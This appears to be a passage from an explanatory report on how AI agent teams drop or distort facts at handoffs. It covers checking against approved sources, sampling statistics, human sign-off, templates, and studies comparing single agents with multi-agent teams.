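Gates and provenance records both start from claims that agents have written, so neither helps much when an agent leaves a fact out. Suppose the fact sheet for the clinic software says text-message reminders work only in the United States. The manager omits the restriction from the brief, and the product page says the software sends reminders. The fact sheet supports every claim on the page, but a Canadian clinic could buy the software for a feature it can't use.

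Reconciliation compares finished work with its source in both directions. A checker looks up every claim on the page in the fact sheet, which exposes inventions and changes. It also checks that the page includes everything it should from the fact sheet, which exposes omissions. This comparison comes late, when other text may already depend on an error, so it works best alongside gates at the handoffs.

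### Why omissions are easy to miss

Omissions can be much more common than hallucinations. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 study by Grolleau and colleagues, in which 25 of 100 AI-written clinical summaries had omissions and two had hallucinations.

AI reviewers are also worse at finding missing facts than added or changed ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made 500 pairs of medical notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. They gave model judges the transcript of the consultation and measured how well they could distinguish the clean notes from the flawed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an addition or a change, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was a missing fact.

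Rewording the prompt and taking votes did not solve the problem. Fox and colleagues suggest that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing specific to check. It helped to have the model work from source to product, listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note. Even so, a system that checked the facts one at a time flagged only 24.6% of the notes that had omissions, and a single prompt with the same steps flagged 36.9%. Both had trouble when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another.

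Some omissions may be impossible to find without the source. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave only the altered papers to eleven AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions.

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, makes a similar point about court filings. If an AI draft leaves out an important precedent, nothing in the draft shows that it is missing, and a lawyer can find it only by redoing the research. A product page is easier to check because the fact sheet is a short, complete list of what the client approved.

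### The investor pages

A designer at a global property company with about 80,000 employees encountered both kinds of error while rebuilding the investor section of its website with Claude. The account comes from Asplund's interview for the research firm Sacra, *UX lead at real estate firm on running a website redesign* (2026). A similar project had taken two designers and ten to fifteen developers about three months. The designer, working alone, made the landing page in two days and ten to twelve other pages in two or three more days.

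Some of Claude's text and numbers looked convincing but existed nowhere in the company. The designer and a senior product director discovered this when they went through the pages, asked where each number came from and could not find a source. The designer then told Claude that the text had to match the existing site exactly. It took a few attempts to get this instruction right, and the designer kept checking each section against the site.

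Claude also left out some of the old site's portraits of executives and board members, sometimes putting the person's initials in their place. The designer downloaded each portrait, uploaded it and told Claude whose it was. A check of the new page's claims could have missed the omissions, since the names and initials may all have been right.

The designer ran three or four chats at once and carried material between them, so this was not a cascade among autonomous agents. The case still shows how AI-written pages can depart from approved content, and how comparing the two can help correct the pages. The designer doesn't say how many details the AI invented or whether the review found them all.

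### A reconciliation table

For an imaginary company's investor page, part of the comparison might look like this.

| Approved item | Published item | Result | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of $2.4 billion in 2025 | Revenue of $2.4 billion in 2025 | Match | None |
| Dividend of $0.35 a share | Dividend of $0.53 a share | Changed | Restore $0.35 |
| Portrait of the finance chief | Blank space | Missing | Insert the approved portrait |
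| Notice that forecasts may prove wrong | Nothing | Missing | Restore the notice |
| Nothing | "Trusted by 500 institutional investors" | Added | Delete, unless the company has a source and approves the claim |

A checker starting from the published page would find the wrong dividend and the 500 investors, but it would find the missing portrait and the missing notice only by starting from the approved list.

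The approved list may itself be out of date, so whoever is responsible for the dividend figure should confirm it before anyone changes the page.

Simple tools can do much of this work. The quickest is a count. If the company approved 12 portraits and the page has 9, three are missing. But a count of everything on the page can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose there are 40 approved items and 41 published ones:

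40 approved = 36 matching + 2 changed + 2 missing

41 published = 36 matching + 2 changed + 3 added

The counts differ by only one, although there are seven discrepancies.

Checking totals can catch changed numbers. If the four quarterly revenue figures on the page don't add up to the approved annual figure, at least one number is wrong. This test would miss the error if two quarters' figures were swapped. Accountants compare file totals with control accounts, and they also count physical assets against the records. GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, a 2024 draft from the US Government Accountability Office, lists both checks.

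When the wording must stay the same, a text comparison program is a better choice than a language model because it can list every difference between the old text and the new. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original document and a copy with parts deleted, and the models did poorly at naming the missing parts, even though simple rules could solve the task. But if an agent has rewritten the whole page, the program will flag nearly every sentence, and someone will have to compare the meaning claim by claim.

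### How well people catch errors

*For the record*, a review article on voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six physicians who worked from the draft removed the error, but the least experienced left it in. Six drafts had omissions, but these may not have been serious, because physicians writing their own notes left out the same items 21 times out of 36.

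Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, compared 565 notes from three commercial products with the transcripts and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes. They also cite a software vendor's study in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. The vendor deliberately used two levels of sensitivity, so the gap doesn't show how many errors the clinicians missed.

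The result of a review also depends heavily on the standard the reviewer applies. When Fox and colleagues replaced a strict instruction to their AI reviewer with a lenient one, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A team therefore has to decide what counts as an error before it can say a page has passed review.

People may also check less when the work looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Claude. When Claude produced something like a document or an app, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, though they could have checked outside the conversation. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the US, and many said they check AI output, for example against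 other online resources. Online resources would be little help in checking a company's unpublished figures.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias, a more general problem in which people rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

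### The limit of spot checks

Checking a random sample takes less time, but it is a poor way to find a few errors. Suppose a website contains 300 facts, 3 of them false, and a person checks 30 at random. That leaves 270 unchecked. The probability that all three false facts are among them is:

(270/300) × (269/299) × (268/298) ≈ 0.73, or 73%

The person will therefore usually find nothing wrong, even if they recognise every false fact they check. They would have to check 189 facts for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three, and 295 for the same chance of finding all three.

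A clean sample also says less about the error rate than people might expect. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a standard formula for the highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after k checks with no errors:

1 − 0.05^(1/k)

After 30 clean checks, this is about 9.5%. Ruling out an error rate above 1% takes 299 clean checks.

It makes sense to check every item that could do serious harm if wrong, such as financial figures and legal notices, and to sample the rest. The amount of checking shouldn't depend on an agent's reputation alone. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked briefs with nine figures each against company filings. When Lijo told it that the drafting agent made a tenth as many errors as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than when it knew the true rate. Wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with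 none when it knew the true rate. The experiment tested one AI model, so people might react differently.

### Who signs off

In accounting, the person who handles the money should not also check the books. The U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Affairs Manual* (2008) bars employees who collect receipts or hold cash from reconciling the related accounts, and says no individual should control all key aspects of a transaction. The rule guards against theft as well as mistakes. For a web page, the main benefit of separating these roles is that the person comparing the page with its source doesn't share the assumptions of whoever produced it.

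For the investor page, one person could direct the agents and another could run the reconciliation. The finance department would approve the figures, the lawyers would approve the notices, and a named person would sign for the whole page. The signer should see the finished page, the list of differences, and what the team did about each difference.

In the website redesign, the first group of managers to review the landing page asked for minor changes to details such as corners and images. The designer then sent the page to a wider group of executives for final sign-off. People who see only the finished page can't tell whether its numbers are real.

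Under a model rule that New York judges have been able to adopt since June 2026, signing a court filing certifies that the signer carefully reviewed any AI-assisted text, but the signature doesn't show that the review was effective. Williams objects that studies of legal AI haven't measured how likely reviewers are to catch its errors, so the courts are relying on a procedure without knowing how well it works.

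### Human judgement as a fixed point

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system serving human purposes will always need human judgement somewhere. It uses the term "anchor" for the point where outside information or human-approved standards enter the system.

The argument begins with the limits of a system's own records. If a page lists 12,000 clinics, it reads the same whether the true number is 12,000 or 1,200. A monitor that reads only the page has to give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same page doesn't help, because the missing information has to come from outside the system's records.

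A program could look up the number in the fact sheet, so this part of the argument doesn't require a person. People are needed to decide which fact sheet is authoritative and who may change it, and Li and colleagues trace that authority to people or institutions. They accept that programs can do routine checks once someone has validated them. The argument therefore supports having people approve the source and settle disagreements more than it supports having them read every page.

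Li and colleagues also say that a person who signs off needs evidence, enough time and the power to stop a release. Otherwise the signer may simply take the blame for a system they could not control.

The main objection is that people can't check AI's work as fast as AI produces it. Litvak writes that humans lack the collective attention to review everything AI will produce, and Li and colleagues agree that verification is already falling behind. Lijo shows how review limits the time AI can save. If a brief takes 90 minutes to write by hand and 25 minutes to review, AI can make the job at most 3.6 times faster, even if it writes the draft instantly. Lijo calculates the same limit for GPT-5 on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, when an expert reviews every output. OpenAI's announcement said leading models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts.

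One answer is to check less often as agents improve. Li and colleagues give a formula for the most steps agents can take between checks while keeping the chance of no errors at or above a chosen target. If each step is right 95% of the time and the target is 50%, the limit is 13 steps. If each step is right 99% of the time, the limit rises to 68. Someone still has to measure how reliable the steps are, and a 50% target would be far too low for a page of financial figures.

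Reconciliation can also reduce how much people have to read. On the page with 40 approved items, a program could confirm the 36 exact matches and leave a person to decide about the seven differences. But this works only if the agents keep the approved wording.

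## Giving agents the source, or using fewer agents

A developer can have an agent insert a placeholder on a page instead of copying out a figure or a legal notice. A program later replaces the placeholder with the approved text from a file, so the agent has no chance to alter the wording.

### Approved text by reference

Suppose the company that sells the clinic software keeps its approved facts in a data file:

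```
clinics_using_software: 1200
clinics_in_country: 40000
reminder_notice: Text-message reminders work only in the United States.
```

The designer agent then writes a template for the page:

```
<h1>{{ clinics_using_software }} clinics use our software</h1>
<p>{{ reminder_notice }}</p>
```

When a program builds the page, it replaces each name in double braces with the value from the file. The headline will show 1200 even if the manager's brief gives 12,000. If the company later corrects the file, the program can rebuild every page that uses the figure. The program can also calculate the share of the country's clinics from the first two lines, so no agent has to do the division.

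This prevents miscopied figures and reworded notices, but other errors remain possible. The file may be wrong. The designer may choose the wrong name and produce a false sentence with an approved number in it, such as "40000 clinics use our software". The designer may also leave out the notice or write "hospitals" instead of "clinics".

A program can catch some of these errors by rejecting templates that lack a required notice or contain a number typed by an agent. It would miss a false figure written in words, such as "nearly a third of all clinics", so someone or something still has to compare the finished page with the fact sheet.

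### Structured data instead of prose

Agents can also pass on facts as structured data. The manager's brief could give the number of clinics in one field, the date in another and any restriction in a third. Software can reject a brief with an empty field and pass the restriction on word for word. A restriction written in prose is easier to weaken. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested several ways this might happen, including summaries that drop a field or turn an instruction to stop into a caveat.

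As with MetaGPT's requirements documents, a set format doesn't make the contents true. Messages also need to be long enough. *TeamGym* (2026) split the information for a decision among several agents and limited the length of their messages. Raising the limit from 32 to 128 tokens increased the success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%, but doubling it to 256 brought no further gain.

### CaveAgent

*CaveAgent* (Ran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets agents work on data without turning it into text. The agent has a Python session that keeps its variables between turns. A developer can put a table of share prices into the session, and the model sees only the table's name, type and description. The model writes code to filter or chart the table, and other software can then retrieve the resulting table or chart from the session. The model sees particular numbers only if its code prints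 them.

Ran and colleagues compared three systems on 30 tasks involving Apple and Google share prices. One alternative could run code in a persistent session but could not pass data objects in or out directly. The other used ordinary text-based tool calls.

| Type of task | CaveAgent | Code without object passing | Text-based tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding data | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Analysing data | 100% | 100% | 10% |
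| Making charts | 90% | 40% | 30% |

Judging by the percentages, there were probably ten tasks of each type, so the 20-point gap in finding data probably amounts to a difference of only two tasks. On Tau2-bench, a larger test with simulated airline and retail customers, CaveAgent beat the models' usual way of calling tools in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 13.5 percentage points. Several of the airline gains were no bigger than the variation between runs.

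These results don't show that CaveAgent prevents factual errors at handoffs. Ran and colleagues attribute the failures in finding data to large tables overflowing the model's context, not to miscopied numbers. They show handoffs between agents only through examples. In one, a manager agent gives raw data to a second agent, takes back a transformed table and passes it to a third without converting it to text. That should keep the numbers intact, but an agent can still misread a printed number when it writes about the table. If several agents share one table, a wrong edit also reaches all of them at once.

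Ordinary files may offer much of the same protection. In a separate test with three models, agents that saved their data in files succeeded about as often as CaveAgent on two of the models, but used more tokens.

### Giving every agent the original documents

The simplest remedy for the clinic page is to give the designer and the engineer the fact sheet. Their instructions can be to take facts from it and use the brief only to find out what to make. A one-page fact sheet adds little for them to read. If the source is a company filing of 50,000 tokens, five agents would read 250,000 tokens between them, so it may be better to let them search it.

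Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested how much a full record helps. Agents played 56 small text games whose rules they had to work out. In the basic chain, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. Liu compared this with three other arrangements. The table shows the average scores of one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in rounds five to eight of the ten games where the chain lost most.

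| What the agent had from earlier rounds | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of playing every round | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as one that had played throughout, so changing agents wasn't harmful in itself. About 70% of the loss came from writing notes from earlier notes. Asking for a structured list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open didn't help (the score was 1.57). When this model's note misstated a rule, the next note repeated the mistake 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time.

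The loss was much smaller across all 56 games, at 0.64 points, and notes based on the full record recovered 0.39 points of it. The agents also had to discover the rules, which is harder than copying a number from a fact sheet. Still, the experiment suggests that an agent writing a summary should work from the original record rather than the last summary.

A full record takes longer to read but can save work later. *Handoff Debt* (2026) studied coding agents that took over unfinished tasks. Agents given the complete log started with a much larger prompt but often used fewer tokens overall, because they had less to rediscover.

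### The data processing inequality

As with summarised memory, a later agent can't recover a detail that a message leaves out unless it can see the source. A single agent doing the whole job would still have that detail in its context.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, state this argument mathematically. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context and M a message that an agent writes from C. The mutual information I(Y;C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. Because M can depend on Y only through C, the data processing inequality gives:

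I(Y;M) ≤ I(Y;C)

The best possible error rate using C is therefore no higher than the best possible rate using M, because an agent with the full context could write the same message itself and then do whatever a later agent would do with it.

The argument favours a single agent only if the later agent has nothing but M. If the later agent also has the source, it has both C and M, and:

I(Y;C,M) = I(Y;C)

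The later agent has lost no information, though the message adds none to the source. The argument also doesn't apply when a later agent looks up something that was never in C, such as a current customer record.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves a related result that when all members of a team have the same evidence and get no outside feedback, their messages can't add information about the answer. Both results are about what a perfect reader could learn. Real models can overlook things in their context, so the team may still reach a better answer by using more computation on the evidence.

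Tran and Kiela tested this weakness by damaging the context of one model, Qwen3-30B. The single agent did better than a chain of agents when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the chain did better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single agent's lead but didn't reverse it.

### Comparisons at equal budgets

A team usually makes more model calls than a single agent, so it may do better just because it uses more computation. Tran and Kiela therefore gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model produces while reasoning. All of them answered questions that required combining several facts.

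| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Chain | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

These are average accuracies over four models and two sets of questions. Tran and Kiela discount the lowest limit because it left almost no room for reasoning. At 10,000 tokens, debate had become nearly as accurate as the single agent, but the chain, which is most like a role-based team, still scored about four points lower than the single agent.

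Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine published studies and found that the result often depended on what the team was compared with. Teams beat a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared against a stronger baseline that sampled several answers. *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) found that a team of a planner, an executor and a critic only tied with a single agent, even when the team could use two to three times as much computation.

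### The scaling study

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* compared single agents with four team layouts. The latest version, from April 2026, covers 260 combinations of layout, model and task set, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six task sets. Teams and single agents had the same tools and matched reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per attempt, but the teams took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns.

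| Layout | Communication | Tasks solved | Error amplification | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | None | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | None between workers | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | Everyone with everyone | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | Through a manager | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | Through a manager, with some direct messages | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

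The April version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* defines the 17.2 figure as a measure of the extra work caused by coordination failures, which it estimates from the agents' logs. The figure doesn't mean 17 times as many wrong answers, since the paper puts the teams' failure rates at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents. The last column, calculated from the overall shares of tasks solved, gives even smaller differences. Google's summary of the paper describes amplification differently, as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result.

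The 17.2 figure also can't measure a cascade from worker to worker, because independent workers never read one another's output. Software just joins their answers. Amplification by itself did not significantly predict performance once the analysis accounted for other features of the teams.

The type of task made a much larger difference. On financial analysis, a team with a manager solved 63.1% of tasks and a single agent solved 34.9%. The work divided naturally, with one agent reading news, another reading company filings and a third assessing the effects on operations. On planning tasks in Minecraft, the single agent scored 56.8% and the teams scored between 17.0% and 34.6%. Each step depended on the one before, and agents wasted effort on separate jobs such as checking an inventory that all of them could already see.

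The study also proposes a rule of thumb that teams stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of tasks. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested this rule on customer service, using a team made up of a database agent, a policy adviser and a manager that spoke to the customer. The team scored on average 28 percentage points lower than a single agent. In the two cases where the rule predicted that a team would help, it scored 13 and 22 points lower.

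This team's design was partly at fault. The database agent carried out only about a quarter of the manager's record-change orders exactly as written. Only the database agent had the specifications of the database tools. Giving them to the manager too might have prevented some of the errors, but Yang and Shi did not rerun the full test with that change. Without the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, with 5.5 times the typical token use.

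### Where teams have an advantage

Teams can explore several approaches at once. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 agents working alone with ten teams of ten, keeping the best result from each group. The teams won on 10 of 12 tasks, which included formal proofs and code for graphics chips. A program could score every attempt.

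These teams had no roles or manager, and their members shared findings in a forum. When the researchers replaced the forum with a manager that assigned the work, the teams did worse on all three reported tasks than agents working alone. The method also needs a reliable way to pick the best result, which for a factual report would require comparing each version with its sources.

Parallel work isn't always faster, either. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams wrote better programs than a single agent, but some took 3.5 to 3.8 times as long.

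Separate contexts are useful when the source material is too long for one agent to read well, but the manager's context still limits the size of the team. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) puts the maximum number of workers reporting directly to one manager at W/m, where W is the number of tokens the manager can read and m is the length of each report in tokens. A manager that can read 200,000 tokens could take 2,000-token reports from at most 100 workers. Those reports can leave out important facts, so the manager should also be able to open the source material.

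A team can also limit what each agent is allowed to do. On the clinic page, the designer could be allowed to read the data file but not change it. Permissions don't replace a check, though. In Yang and Shi's team, only the database agent could change records, but it couldn't refuse an order, and the team didn't measurably reduce wrongful changes.

A team can also benefit from a reviewer that didn't write the draft, provided the reviewer has the original source. But a developer can add such a reviewer to a single writing agent without also creating a manager, a designer and an engineer.

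### A single agent still needs a check

Using one agent removes the handoffs, but not the agent's own errors. In the redesign of the investor pages, one designer directing Claude still had to remove invented text and numbers. The scaling study reports baseline rates of 21% to 24% for numerical drift, meaning calculated results more than 5% from the true value. Teams with a manager reduced the rate to 18%.

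A single agent can also find the correct answer but fail to report it. Tran and Kiela examined 72 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash got wrong as a single agent but right as a chain of agents. In nine of them, the correct answer appeared in the single agent's reasoning but not in its final reply.

The manager made its error on the clinic page even though it had the fact sheet in its context. One agent doing all three jobs could make the same mistake, and preventing it would still require a template or a gate.
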